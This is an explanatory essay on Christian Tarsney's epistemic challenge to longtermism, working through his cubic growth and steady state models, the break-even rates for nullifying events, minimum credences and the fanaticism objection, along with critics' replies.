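# Tarsney's epistemic challenge to longtermism and the washing-out of far-future effects

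## What it means for effects on the far future to wash out

Longtermism is the view that possible effects on the far future mainly determine what people ought to do in most of the most important choices they now face. The epistemic challenge to longtermism is the objection that nobody can foresee those effects well enough for them to carry such weight. The stakes rise the further ahead one looks, but foresight gets worse, so the dispute is over whether the stakes grow faster than our ability to predictably influence the future declines. The philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to answer this question quantitatively in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He presented the argument in a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in June 2019, a working paper was circulating by October of that year, and the journal *Synthese* published the article in 2023.

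Tarsney puts the boundary between the near and the far future 1,000 years from now. The "ought" in the definition refers to what a person should do given the probabilities her evidence supports and how much someone of ordinary mental ability can infer from that evidence. An action that happens to save civilization in the year 9000, for reasons no one could have guessed, therefore does not support longtermism. Some definitions of longtermism are weaker. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, which could be true even if near-term effects settled most choices.

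The argument for longtermism relies on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has the same expected value as saving five for certain. Far-future outcomes can have enormous value, partly because the far future may be so long. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, some 500 million years may pass before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life, a period half a million times as long as the near future. A civilization that settled other stars, even if it spread at a small fraction of the speed of light, could also draw on vastly more resources than Earth offers. In the talk, Tarsney quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could support 10^54 years of subjective life if its inhabitants were simulated human minds.

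An action's effects wash out when the expected difference it makes shrinks over time. If it shrinks fast enough, the total expected difference stays small however long the future is. If an action raises by one in 100,000 the chance that each of the next 500 million years goes better, the expected gain equals 5,000 years of certain improvement. This calculation assumes that the increase in probability stays the same for all 500 million years.

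### How far ahead people can forecast

Tarsney gives four reasons to be pessimistic about prediction. Experts in politics and economics have often forecast badly, in some settings hardly better than chance, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005. In the few studies that compare short with long horizons, accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Complex systems can be chaotic, meaning that minute differences in starting conditions grow into large ones later, and if societies behave like this in the respects that matter, no feasible measurement of the present would be exact enough. History, finally, offers few people who foresaw the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead. (Tarsney allows for some arguable exceptions, such as founders of dynasties who predicted the fortunes of distant heirs better than chance.)

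None of this is decisive. Tarsney points out that accuracy in Tetlock's early data fell towards chance over five years but stayed above it. It is also not obvious that societies are chaotic in the relevant way. Older long-range forecasts are poor evidence in either direction. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more and learned little from them, because the forecasters were often vague, rarely gave probabilities, and mostly left no baseline for judging how hard their questions were.

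Better data came from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), who scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, on questions that had come due by 2022, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. Error was measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that always predicted the true frequency of such events, which no one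 could have known at the time. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a significant difference, and error grew with the horizon two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons.

This is evidence against the claim that forecasting 25 years out is impossible, but it doesn't support much more than that. Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving variables to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, the samples were small, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. They accept that sceptics can reply that the questions were easy and the period calm. The evidence from economic series is similar. Lunsford and West, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, find that simple statistical models, including a random walk for variables that drift, are reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. But calibration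 only means that outcomes fall inside the forecast range about as often as they should, and under a random walk that range keeps widening as the horizon lengthens.

All of this evidence stops well short of the far future. Twenty-five years is a fortieth of the way to Tarsney's boundary, and Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that reach beyond a century. The evidence also concerns the wrong kind of prediction. Someone deciding what to do needs to know how the world will differ if she does one thing instead of another, and whether the difference matters. The 2019 working paper gives two examples of easy long-range predictions that don't help with such decisions. Anyone can predict that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but nobody can do anything about it. Shining a laser pointer at the sky does determine where some photons will be in a billion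 years, but there is no reason to care where they end up.

### Two ways for a difference to wash out

Suppose an action can affect the far future only by changing the probability that the world is in some state S. The expected difference the action makes at a given time is then the change in the probability of S at that time, multiplied by how much better S is, in expectation, than its absence. Either factor can shrink, and the two cases are easy to confuse because people describe both as washing out.

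The change in probability shrinks when later events undo the difference or make it redundant. For example, a parliament might repeal a law that reformers worked for, or other reformers might have passed the same law 30 years later anyway. From then on, the law is the same as it would have been without the first reformers' effort.

In the other case, the law stays in force for 5,000 years and would not otherwise have existed, but nobody can say whether it is still a good law. It might protect a liberty that people still need, or block a remedy for some problem that no one alive today could describe. If the good and bad possibilities balance, the expected difference is zero even though the actual difference may be huge.

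### Persistent differences

Tarsney's own analysis concerns persistent-difference strategies, in which someone tries to put the world into a better state that will endure, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Preventing human extinction is the standard example, but improving values or institutions can qualify too. Tarsney names four factors on which the expected value of such a strategy depends. A campaign to write judicial independence into a country's constitution, with invented numbers, illustrates each one.

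Importance is how much better things go, at a given time, with independent courts than without them. If the country's judges would rule much the same way under either arrangement, the campaign achieves little even when it wins. Tractability is how much the campaign raises the probability that the clause is in force at some future date, say from 60 to 65 per cent. Persistence depends on the risk that the clause, once adopted, will disappear, for example 1 per cent a year. Complement persistence is how long the country would remain without the clause if it were not adopted now. If a later movement would have had a 2 per cent chance each year of securing the clause, this campaign's defeat would probably have mattered for no more than a few generations.

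On these figures, the campaign's five-point advantage shrinks by 3 per cent a year, because repeal and later adoption both reduce it. Half of it is gone after 23 years and 95 per cent after a century. Summed over all time, the campaign adds an expected 20 months of independent courts, and it would add no more if the country lasted 500 million years. If the yearly probabilities of repeal and later adoption were one in a million each, the same five-point advantage would add an expected 25,000 years.

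Some longtermist strategies do not have this form. Speeding up economic growth makes people better off at each later date without moving the world into a state it would never have reached. Similarly, if a society's moral values change at random, with a step up or down equally likely, pushing them up one step permanently raises their expected level by one step, even though they never settle at any level. Tarsney sets such cases aside, reasoning that longtermism survives the challenge if even one type of strategy does. But showing that every persistent-difference strategy fails would not be enough to refute longtermism, because these other strategies might still succeed.

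### Control, knowledge and persistence

A sceptic might think that nothing we can do would improve the far future much, however well informed we were. Tarsney calls this the control challenge. The epistemic challenge is that there may well be actions that would improve it much, but we cannot tell them apart from actions that do harm or nothing at all. In the constitution example, the control challenge is that no clause stays in force for more than a few centuries, whoever drafts it. The epistemic challenge is that some combination of wording, institutions and traditions would keep a clause in force for millennia, but no one knows which.

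To separate the two, Tarsney imagines an agent with ordinary human powers who knows the objective chance of every consequence of every action open to her, but not how the chance events will turn out. She could still search through every sequence of actions she could perform, including every book she could write. One of those books would contain instructions that put civilization on a good long-term course, along with new theorems and correct predictions striking enough to make the right people follow the instructions. Tarsney concludes that longtermism would almost certainly be true for her, so if it is false for us, the reason is our ignorance.

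The argument is persuasive about a person's options as a whole, but much less so about any particular option. Even this agent might be unable to influence the far future through constitutions, and would then do something else. The distinction between weakness and ignorance matters little in practice, as Tarsney accepts, because an action's low expected value counts against it either way.

Tarsney's more consequential choice is to focus on persistence. Persistence scepticism is the view that attempts to improve the far future fail mainly because the differences they make do not last. Tarsney considers it the most plausible form of empirical doubt, for two reasons. First, naive estimates of the value of preventing extinction exceed any near-term benefit by many orders of magnitude, so dividing a project's importance or tractability by 1,000 would often leave it far ahead. A yearly risk of interruption,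 however, compounds like a discount rate and can remove almost all of the value. Second, doubts about persistence count specifically against long-term projects, while doubts about importance and tractability apply to near-term projects too. For example, if people soon get used to better circumstances and end up no happier, a cash grant and a constitution both lose value.

However, the arithmetical point has a gap. Importance is itself an expected difference in value, so someone with no idea whether S will still be better than its absence in 100,000 years may set its importance at zero. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, among other critics, raises this doubt, and showing that S lasts does not answer it.

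### Estimates that grow noisier with time

Duncan Webb's model of 2021, which the research group Rethink Priorities later fitted to data, treats the problem as one of noise. An altruist estimates the benefit of an action at each future time t. The estimate is right on average, but it contains random error whose variance, f(t), grows with t. Before making any estimate the altruist expects a benefit of zero, with a variance σ² that is the same for every date. If both the benefit and the error follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule gives a revised expectation equal to the estimate multiplied by

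D(t) = 1 / (1 + f(t)/σ²).

D is one half when the error has the same variance as the prior belief, and it approaches zero as the error grows without limit. How much this weakens the case for longtermism depends on how fast f grows. For an action that appears to bring a constant benefit forever, the discounted total is infinite if f grows in proportion to time or more slowly. If f grows as a higher power of time, the total is finite, and a near-term benefit can exceed it.

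Rethink Priorities estimated how quickly noise grows using eight randomized trials of programmes in poor and middle-income countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The researchers used a statistical model trained on separate data to predict each programme's later effects from its early ones, at horizons of 1 to 20 years, and compared the predictions with the trial results. With effects measured in standard deviations, the squared error grew by 0.0009 a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, an estimate would retain 10 per cent of its face value after 561 years, about 6 per cent at Tarsney's boundary of 1,000 years, and 1 per cent after 6,168 years.

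These numbers are fragile. The confidence interval for the yearly increase in noise includes zero, which would mean that distance in time makes no difference, and its upper end would cut the 561 years to 158. The 561 years also depends on a straight-line extrapolation, which the post itself calls heroic. If the noise grows at an increasing or decreasing rate instead, the figure could be anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years.

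Webb's model suits ordinary actions, such as giving a poor family money, whose influence mixes with countless other events until nobody can trace it. The effect need not disappear, since the altruist's prior allows for benefits or harms as large in the year 10,000 as next year, but her knowledge of which it will be fades. The model works less well for lasting states. If humanity will either die out this century or become secure, uncertainty is greatest now, and anyone who knew which had happened could say a good deal about the next 10,000 years. A model with steadily growing noise does not capture that pattern. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that a model in Tarsney's style, in which outside events knock the world out of a stable state, may suit preventing extinction better, but adds that its parameters are much harder to estimate from data.

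### What Tarsney grants

Tarsney makes three assumptions that favour longtermism and calls them, together, expectational utilitarianism. The first is that rational people assign precise probabilities to whatever bears on their decisions. The second is that welfare is all that matters morally, and the value of an outcome is the total welfare it contains, counted equally whenever it occurs. The third is that people ought to choose the action with the highest expected value.

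Each of these assumptions has opponents. Some philosophers think that evidence about remote matters supports only a range of probabilities, others that we have no duty to create additional happy people, and others that it is fanatical to let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decide a choice. Tarsney returns to fanaticism after working through the models, but initially grants all three assumptions so that anyone who still rejects longtermism must do so on empirical grounds. For the empirical questions, Tarsney generally picks figures unfavourable to longtermism, so that a result in its favour is harder to dismiss.

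## Tarsney's two models and what they show

Tarsney tests persistence scepticism on a choice between two ways of spending $1 million. Option N pays for public health programmes in poor countries. Option L pays for work, such as research on pandemics from new pathogens, to reduce existential risks (dangers that could end civilization or permanently ruin its prospects). Tarsney chose existential risk because the relevant numbers are easier to estimate for it than for other persistent-difference strategies.

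The value of N comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose lowest estimate in 2021 was about $3,000 per life saved, through vitamin A supplements. At that price, $1 million saves about 333 lives. Tarsney counts each as 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years lived in good health), and calls the total of 10,000 QALYs one valon. Doing nothing with the money has a value of zero, so L beats N if its expected value, EV(L), is above one valon. Only far-future benefits count towards EV(L).

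### Events that cancel the difference

L is meant to raise the probability that the world is in state S when the far future begins, at t = 0. The world is in S if an intelligent civilization exists somewhere in the part of the universe we could reach from Earth. Suppose L succeeds, and humanity is alive at t = 0 when it would otherwise have died out. This success makes a difference until the first exogenous nullifying event (ENE), after which the world would be in the same state whether or not humanity had survived to t = 0.

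A negative ENE is a later catastrophe, such as a self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen. If one destroys civilization 50,000 years into the far future, the universe is as empty from then on as it would have been without L. A positive ENE creates a civilization where there was none. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, in a 2022 critique of the paper, illustrate both with a donor who has reduced the risk of nuclear war. An asteroid might later wipe out the civilization the donor helped to save. Or, had the war happened, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth and taken humanity's place, or aliens might have settled the vacant region. In each case the donor's work stops producing benefits.

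"Exogenous" means only that the choice between N and L does not affect the probability of these events. A civilization may well cause them itself. The model's treatment of positive ENEs is also unfavorable to L, because it omits humanity's possible head start. A replacement species would start from nothing, while humanity might by then have settled a large part of the galaxy.

Tarsney assumes that ENEs occur at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance that none occurs in a short interval of d years is then about 1 − rd, and multiplying these chances over all the short intervals up to year t gives e^(−rt) as the chance that none has occurred by then. If r is one in 10,000, that chance is 37 per cent after 10,000 years, 0.7 per cent after 50,000 and 0.005 per cent after 100,000.

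### The cubic growth model

In the cubic growth model, civilization eventually starts to settle other stars and spreads in every direction at a constant speed. The settled region is a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time, so the number of stars inside it grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that value grows in step with the resources those stars provide. The expected value of L is

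EV(L) = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ · n(s(t − tₗ))] · e^(−rt) dt.

The first factor, p, is the amount by which L raises the probability of S at t = 0. The expression in square brackets is how much better the world is at time t with a civilization than without one. Multiplying it by e^(−rt) leaves only the part that still depends on what happened at t = 0. The integral adds this up over all years until T, when the universe can no longer support intelligent life.

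Inside the brackets, vₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, which Tarsney sets at roughly today's level of 6 billion QALYs, or 6×10^5 valons. Each settled star adds vₛ, which is 3×10^4 valons a year if the average star supports 300 million people with lives about as good as happy lives today. Tarsney admits the 300 million figure is fairly arbitrary and discusses a vastly higher one for stars that power simulated minds.

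The function n(x) counts the stars within x light years of Earth, and s(t − tₗ) is the distance settlers have covered by time t if they leave at time tₗ and travel at speed s. Tarsney sets tₗ to 0 and s to a tenth of the speed of light. Within 130,000 light years, a distance that takes in the whole Milky Way, n(x) equals (4/3)πx³d, where d is 2.2×10^-5 stars per cubic light year. Beyond that, the density drops to 2.9×10^-10, the average for the surrounding supercluster, so growth becomes much slower once settlers have filled the galaxy. T is 10^14 years, about when the last stars burn out, but its value hardly affects the comparison with N. The departure date also matters little, since a delay of 500 years would lower the break-even value of r by less than 2 per cent.

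### What $1 million buys

To estimate p, Tarsney first asks how much humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years if it devoted all its time and resources to that goal. One percentage point seems a safe minimum. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year supply 10^13 hours of labour annually, or 10^16 over the millennium. Hiring ten people for a year with $1 million buys 20,000 hours, or 2×10^-12 of the total. Multiplying one percentage point by that fraction gives p = 2×10^-14, or one chance in 50 trillion.

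This figure is probably far too low. The first dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the average dollar would if everyone worked on it, and money spent now can prevent catastrophes that money spent in 500 years cannot. Tarsney compares the figure with two published estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity implies a p of at least 6×10^-14, and perhaps up to 8×10^-10. Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point implies a p of at least 10^-7, five million times the model's figure.

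If Todd is right, the case for L barely depends on the far future. Forty more years of life for each of 8 billion people comes to 3.2×10^11 QALYs, and a 10^-7 chance of securing them is worth about three valons, provided the catastrophe would otherwise have come soon. Friedman and colleagues point out that people can favour reducing existential risk without being longtermists. With Tarsney's p, the same benefit is worth only about two days of healthy life, so leaving it out makes no difference.

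### How often nullifying events might happen

The rate r is the hardest number to estimate. It combines the chance of catastrophe in the far future with the chances that a new species or an alien civilization would take our place. Tarsney finds it plausible that catastrophes will be no more frequent in the far future than now, and that the rate today is at most 0.01 per year. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knows of is the astronomer Martin Rees's, which Tarsney reads as even odds that humanity will not survive the century. That is about 0.007 per year.

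Evidence about replacements is even thinner. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord resampled published estimates of how often intelligent civilizations arise and found plausible values spanning more than 200 orders of magnitude. The evolution of another intelligent species on Earth is less uncertain, since complex life already exists here, but the step from ordinary mammalian intelligence to ours has happened only once. Tarsney considers it safe to assume that positive ENEs of both kinds together occur at most once in a million years, but sees no clear reason to rule out a total rate of 10^-20 per year or less, and so reports results for a wide range of values.

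| r (ENEs per year) | Average wait for the first ENE | EV(L) in valons | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 100 years | 0.00000123 | 542 years |
| 10^-3 | 1,000 years | 0.000344 | 10,000 years |
| 1.35×10^-4 | 7,400 years | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 10^-4 | 10,000 years | 3.32 | 100,000 years |
| 10^-5 | 100,000 years | 33,200 | 1 million years |
| 10^-6 | 1 million years | 4.74×10^7 | 5.6 million years |
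| 10^-8 | 100 million years | 4.49×10^11 | 1 billion years |

L beats N if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3 per cent per century. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower than that, but not obviously so. Aliens and successor species cannot change this result by themselves, since even at a rate of one ENE per million years, L is worth 47 million times as much as N.

The value also arrives well before trillions of years have passed. When r is 10^-5, the yearly contribution peaks after 300,000 years, and almost all the value has arrived within two million. Tarsney infers that if rates of this order are typical, we should be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years. But even the break-even case involves a very large civilization. The yearly contribution in that case peaks after 22,000 years, when settlers have reached about a million stars with some 300 trillion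 inhabitants, and the chance that no ENE has yet occurred is only 5 per cent.

### Why r matters more than p

Tarsney gives no short formula for these totals, but one is easy to derive for r of about 10^-5 or more. At such rates nearly all the value arrives before settlers reach the edge of the galaxy, so we can treat the density of stars as constant and let the integral run forever. The integral of e^(−rt) is 1/r, and that of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. This gives

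EV(L) ≈ p × [vₑ/r + 8π·vₛ·d·s³/r⁴].

With the values above, the Earth term is 1.2×10^-8/r and the settlement term is 3.3×10^-16/r⁴. At r = 10^-4 these are 0.00012 and 3.3 valons, so nearly all the value comes from other stars. The formula fails for much smaller rates. At r = 10^-6 it gives 330 million valons, seven times too many, because it doesn't account for the edge of the galaxy.

Near the break-even point, only the settlement term matters. It is proportional to p/r⁴, so the break-even rate is proportional to the fourth root of p. Making p 10,000 times larger raises the break-even rate only about tenfold, to roughly 0.0014 per year. Using a public health programme ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's best as the comparison would lower it only from 0.000135 to 0.000076. People who disagree enormously about what $1 million achieves can therefore still agree on which option is better,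 as long as they roughly agree about r.

Speed matters more than p, because the formula contains the cube of speed. Tarsney concedes that it is generous to let each star yield its full value as soon as settlers arrive. The philosopher David Thorstad also objects to the pace of settlement, arguing that people would have little reason to move to another planet until they had filled the one they were on. He calculates that if settling each planet takes 1,000 years, the break-even rate falls from 1.34 per cent per century to about 0.145 per cent. The approximation gives a similar answer. If settlers stop for 1,000 years every five light years, they advance at about a twentieth of their former speed, and the break-even rate drops roughly tenfold.

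### The steady state model

Civilization may never settle other stars, because it cannot or does not want to. In the steady state model it stays in the Solar System and produces the same value every year:

EV(L) = p × vₑ × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × vₑ × (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

Tarsney now sets T at 500 million years, the limit set by the brightening Sun, and leaves p and vₑ unchanged. L then beats N only if r is below about 1.2×10^-8 per year, or one ENE in 83 million years. This condition is very demanding. Tarsney thinks the annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth plausibly exceeds that rate by itself, and a civilization in a single star system is probably more vulnerable to catastrophe than one spread across many.

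Even if no ENE ever occurred, L would be worth only six valons. Tarsney suggests that an error of one or two orders of magnitude in the value of N would not much change the main conclusions. That holds for the cubic growth model, but in the steady state model with these cautious inputs, a near-term programme ten times as good as N would be better than L at every value of r. Tarsney mentions animal welfare as an area where such programmes may exist.

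The cautious inputs matter much more here than in the cubic growth model, because the break-even rate rises almost in direct proportion to p and vₑ. Thornley highlights Tarsney's more generous case in *Summary*, a digest of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute. If $1 million buys a one in 10 billion reduction in risk (p = 10^-10), and the Solar System comes to support 100 times as much value as it does today, L wins whenever r is below about 0.006 per year. Tarsney thinks a civilization on one planet could realistically stay below that rate. With Todd's p of 10^-7 and today's level of value, the threshold would be 0.06, several times higher than even Rees's estimate of present risk. The case for L therefore depends on space settlement only if $1 million reduces risk by very little.

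### The time of perils

Many people who worry about existential risk would reject a constant r. They think new technologies have made catastrophe unusually likely in our time, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, and that the risk will fall if we get through it. Some such fall seems necessary for L to have the higher expected value on the cautious inputs, and the value of surviving depends more on that fall when the present risk is higher. At a 2008 workshop on catastrophic risks, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, which is about 0.0023 per year. If that rate continued forever, L would be worth less than a 50,000th of a valon in the cubic growth model.

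Thorstad doubts that they will be. Thorstad argues that people who think present risk is high can defend the astronomical value of reducing it only if the dangerous period is short and risk then falls by orders of magnitude, and that the usual arguments do not establish this. Tarsney shares some of these doubts. Settling space would protect civilization against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less against engineered pathogens, nuclear war or artificial superintelligence, which are arguably the larger risks. The dangers that most worry people today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, and further technology may create others.

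Tarsney replies that the models begin only 1,000 years from now. If there is a time of perils, it will plausibly be over by then, and the risk may be roughly constant afterwards. As Thornley notes, a constant rate is therefore compatible with the time of perils hypothesis. This answers the objection to constancy, but it gives no reason to think the rate will be low. How low it must be depends on the model. Starting from the workshop's 0.0023 per year, a 17-fold fall is enough for L to beat N if civilization spreads through the galaxy, but the risk has to fall by a factor of about 190,000 if civilization stays in the Solar System. So in the cubic growth model, L can beat N without the drop of many orders of magnitude that Thorstad demands, though only by a small margin.

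Friedman and colleagues identify a problem with setting t = 0 at 1,000 years from now. ENEs cannot occur before t = 0, so L's effect seems guaranteed to persist for the first 1,000 years, which a persistence sceptic is unlikely to accept. Strictly, it is not guaranteed, because p is the change in the probability that civilization exists at t = 0. If the money averts a pandemic but a war destroys humanity 300 years later, L has failed, and p should already reflect that possibility. At the workshop's rate, humanity would have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving those 1,000 years.

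But the objection does show how little support there is for p. Tarsney models persistence carefully from the year 1,000 onwards, but for everything before that he relies on a guess that all of humanity's efforts could improve its chances by one percentage point. Friedman and colleagues add that well-meant spending can backfire, for instance if a dangerous pathogen escapes from a laboratory studying it. They also complain that the model leaves out gradual fading, as when leaders trained to defuse conflicts retire and their successors lack that training. For L, such fading is another reason to lower p, since the training only has to last until the danger has passed. For a reform that must survive into the far future, a steady fade would act like a higher r.

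In the cubic growth model, these doubts would have to be extreme to matter much. A sceptic who divided p by 10,000 would lower the break-even rate to one ENE in about 74,000 years. In the steady state model, with Earth's value at today's level, L loses at every value of r if p is less than a sixth of Tarsney's figure.

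## Uncertainty about the models and the reliance on tiny probabilities

Calculating a break-even rate requires choosing a model and assigning values to all its other parameters. Someone who wants to maximize expected value has to work out what L is worth under every hypothesis she takes seriously, then average the results, weighting each by its probability. Using only the most plausible value for each quantity would mislead her.

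Suppose she is certain that civilization will settle the galaxy, and thinks r is equally likely to be 10^-3 or 10^-5. Her average estimate of r is about 5×10^-4, and if that were the true rate, L would be worth only 0.005 valons. But L is worth 0.000344 valons if r is 10^-3 and 33,200 valons if r is 10^-5, so its expected value is 16,600 valons. Even if she gave the lower rate only a 1 per cent chance, L would be worth 332 valons.

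Speed works similarly. In the 2019 talk, Tarsney defended a tenth of the speed of light as a simple way to allow for uncertainty about how fast settlers will travel. Because the formula cubes the speed, a 1 per cent chance of settlement at 0.8 times the speed of light (0.8c), with no settlement otherwise, is worth as much within the galaxy as certain settlement at about 0.17c.

### Minimum credences

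Ideally, we would assign a full probability distribution to every uncertain quantity, but Tarsney avoids this because the answer would depend heavily on the probabilities of extreme values, about which there is almost no evidence. He asks instead how much credence, or degree of belief, a reasonable person must at least give to certain favourable hypotheses. His minimum is 1 in 1,000 for the cubic growth model. Given that model, he proposes at least 1 in 1,000 for r of 10^-6 or less, 1 in 100 for speeds of 0.8c or more, and 1 in a million for the "Dyson spheres" scenario.

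In that scenario, structures around each star capture most of its energy and use it to run simulated minds with happy lives. Tarsney puts the yield at 10^20 valons per star per year, against 30,000 in the cautious version of the model. (The figure comes from Bostrom's estimate of 10^25 lives per star, which at 10,000 QALYs to the valon would actually give 10^21.)

Tarsney gets a lower bound on EV(L) by assigning all the remaining probability to the steady state model, with an r of 10^-3 and the earlier cautious values.

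| Hypotheses given minimum credence | Joint credence | Lowest EV(L) in valons |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 10^-3 | 0.0000123 |
| Settlement, high speed | 10^-5 | 0.0000138 |
| Settlement, low r | 10^-6 | 47 |
| Settlement, Dyson spheres | 10^-9 | 1,110 |
| Settlement, low r, Dyson spheres | 10^-12 | 1.58×10^11 |
| All four | 10^-14 | 1.6×10^11 |

The joint credence in settlement and a low r is 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6, and L is worth 4.74×10^7 valons if both hold, so they contribute 10^-6 × 4.74×10^7 = 47.4 valons. L would still match N if the joint credence were one in 47 million. Adding high speed barely changes most of these totals, but it raises the 1,110 valons from settlement and Dyson spheres to about 6,760.

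One referee thought much lower credences might be reasonable for the Dyson spheres scenario and for speeds of 0.8c, perhaps as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney considers this overconfident, because the technologies look feasible and a civilization could use the extra resources for almost any goal. But he accepts that the evidence does not settle the matter, and encourages readers to redo the calculation with their own numbers. The referee's credences would make the contribution of Dyson spheres negligible, but they would not change the figure of 47 valons.

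To get the totals that include Dyson spheres, Tarsney also assumes that the expected value of each settled star is at least zero if the Dyson sphere scenario is false. A one-in-a-million credence that stars will power equally vast numbers of miserable minds would cancel the whole gain.

### Why an uncertain rate acts like a falling one

Uncertainty about r also changes the expected risk over time. Suppose the true rate is constant, and we give a credence of 0.999 to a rate of 10^-3 and 0.001 to a rate of 10^-6. At first, the chance of an ENE in the coming year is almost exactly 10^-3. But a civilization is much more likely to go thousands of years without an ENE if the true rate is low, so each quiet year is evidence for the lower rate. After t quiet years, the odds between the two rates are

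0.999 · e^(−0.001t) : 0.001 · e^(−0.000001t).

These are equal after about 6,900 years, when the chance of an exogenous nullifying event (ENE) in the next year has fallen to about 0.0005. After 20,000 years, that chance is very close to 10^-6.

This can happen even if the world becomes no safer. The probability of reaching year 6,900 without an ENE is only about 1 in 500, but long futures without one account for nearly all the expected value. In the cubic growth model, the higher rate contributes about 0.0003 valons to EV(L) and the lower rate contributes 47,400. Critics who assume a single rate of decay therefore leave out most of the expected value for someone who is uncertain about the rate.

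This partly answers those who ask for a reason to think that risk will fall. But it only helps someone who already gives the low rate some credence, and sceptics can ask why they should.

### Where the credences come from

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, criticizes longtermists who respond to doubts about a claim by giving it a modest probability and arguing that the stakes are high enough to support their conclusion anyway, a move he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. He is replying to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and a blogger rather than to Tarsney, but the criticism also applies to minimum credences.

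Thorstad objects that anyone can invent high-stakes hypotheses. One of his examples is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would assign it a probability below 10^-100. Most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because so many of them are incompatible with one another. He thinks the same may be true of the claim that existential risk is now 10 to 20 per cent per century, will soon drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and will then stay low for a million years or more. He does not find it obvious that this claim deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10^-15.

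Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's post that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting probabilities as the default and require everyone else to argue for theirs. Chappell also thinks that ruling out interstellar settlement within the next two millennia is far too confident.

Tarsney's lower limit of 47 valons requires weaker assumptions than the claim Thorstad attacks. An r of 10^-6 is about 0.01 per cent per century, roughly a thousandth of the present risk in Thorstad's example. A joint credence of one in 47 million in that rate and in space settlement is enough, and a lower credence seems hard to justify. But Tarsney offers little positive evidence for either, and at a joint credence of 10^-15 they would add almost nothing to the expected value.

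Thorstad also argues that repeated appeals to small probabilities weaken the case for L, since each one multiplies L's value by another small number. Tarsney himself mentions one such extension. If we also maximize expected value when unsure which moral theory is true, a small credence in total utilitarianism could be enough to favor longtermism, because that theory puts so much value at stake in the far future. Whether we should treat moral uncertainty this way is controversial. If L starts at 47 valons and the alternative theories give its far-future effects no weight, L would still come out ahead with a credence of 1 in 10 in the relevant moral theory, but not with 1 in 100.

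### The fanaticism objection

Even someone who accepts the minimum credences may think it fanatical to let such small probabilities decide the choice. The objection to L runs as follows:

1. L has a higher expected value than N only because of outcomes with a minuscule total probability.
2. Nobody is required to give up a large and fairly certain benefit for a minuscule probability of a better outcome, however good that outcome would be.
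3. So L's higher expected value does not show that anyone ought to choose it.

The numbers behind the 47 valons support the claim about L. On Tarsney's cautious estimate, $1 million has a probability of 2×10^-14 of making the difference between survival and extinction. L beats N only if, in addition, space is settled and r is low, and we gave those two conditions a joint credence of 10^-6. The probability of all three is 2×10^-20, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 65 times in a row. Adding Dyson spheres makes L look billions of times better, but the probability of the outcome that its advantage depends on falls to 2×10^-26. N can be expected to save about 333 lives.

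The claim about what people are required to do rests largely on intuition. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, suggests that most of us do not think it irrational to take such a long shot, but think a person may instead choose a high probability of doing a large amount of good.

### Measuring how Pascalian a choice is

Tarsney proposes a rough measure of how much a choice depends on extreme possibilities. The method orders each option's possible payoffs from worst to best, removes a probability of μ from each end, and calculates the expected values of what remains. Tarsney calls the smallest μ that changes which option is best μ*, and scores the choice as 1 − 2μ*. A score close to 1 means that removing a tiny part of each tail would change which option is best.

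For example, compare saving one life for certain with a 40 per cent chance of saving five. The gamble has the higher expected value until we cut a third of the probability from each end. That leaves a third of the probability, so the score is one third. If the gamble is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives, cutting only 0.0008 from each end makes the certain option better, and the score is 0.9984.

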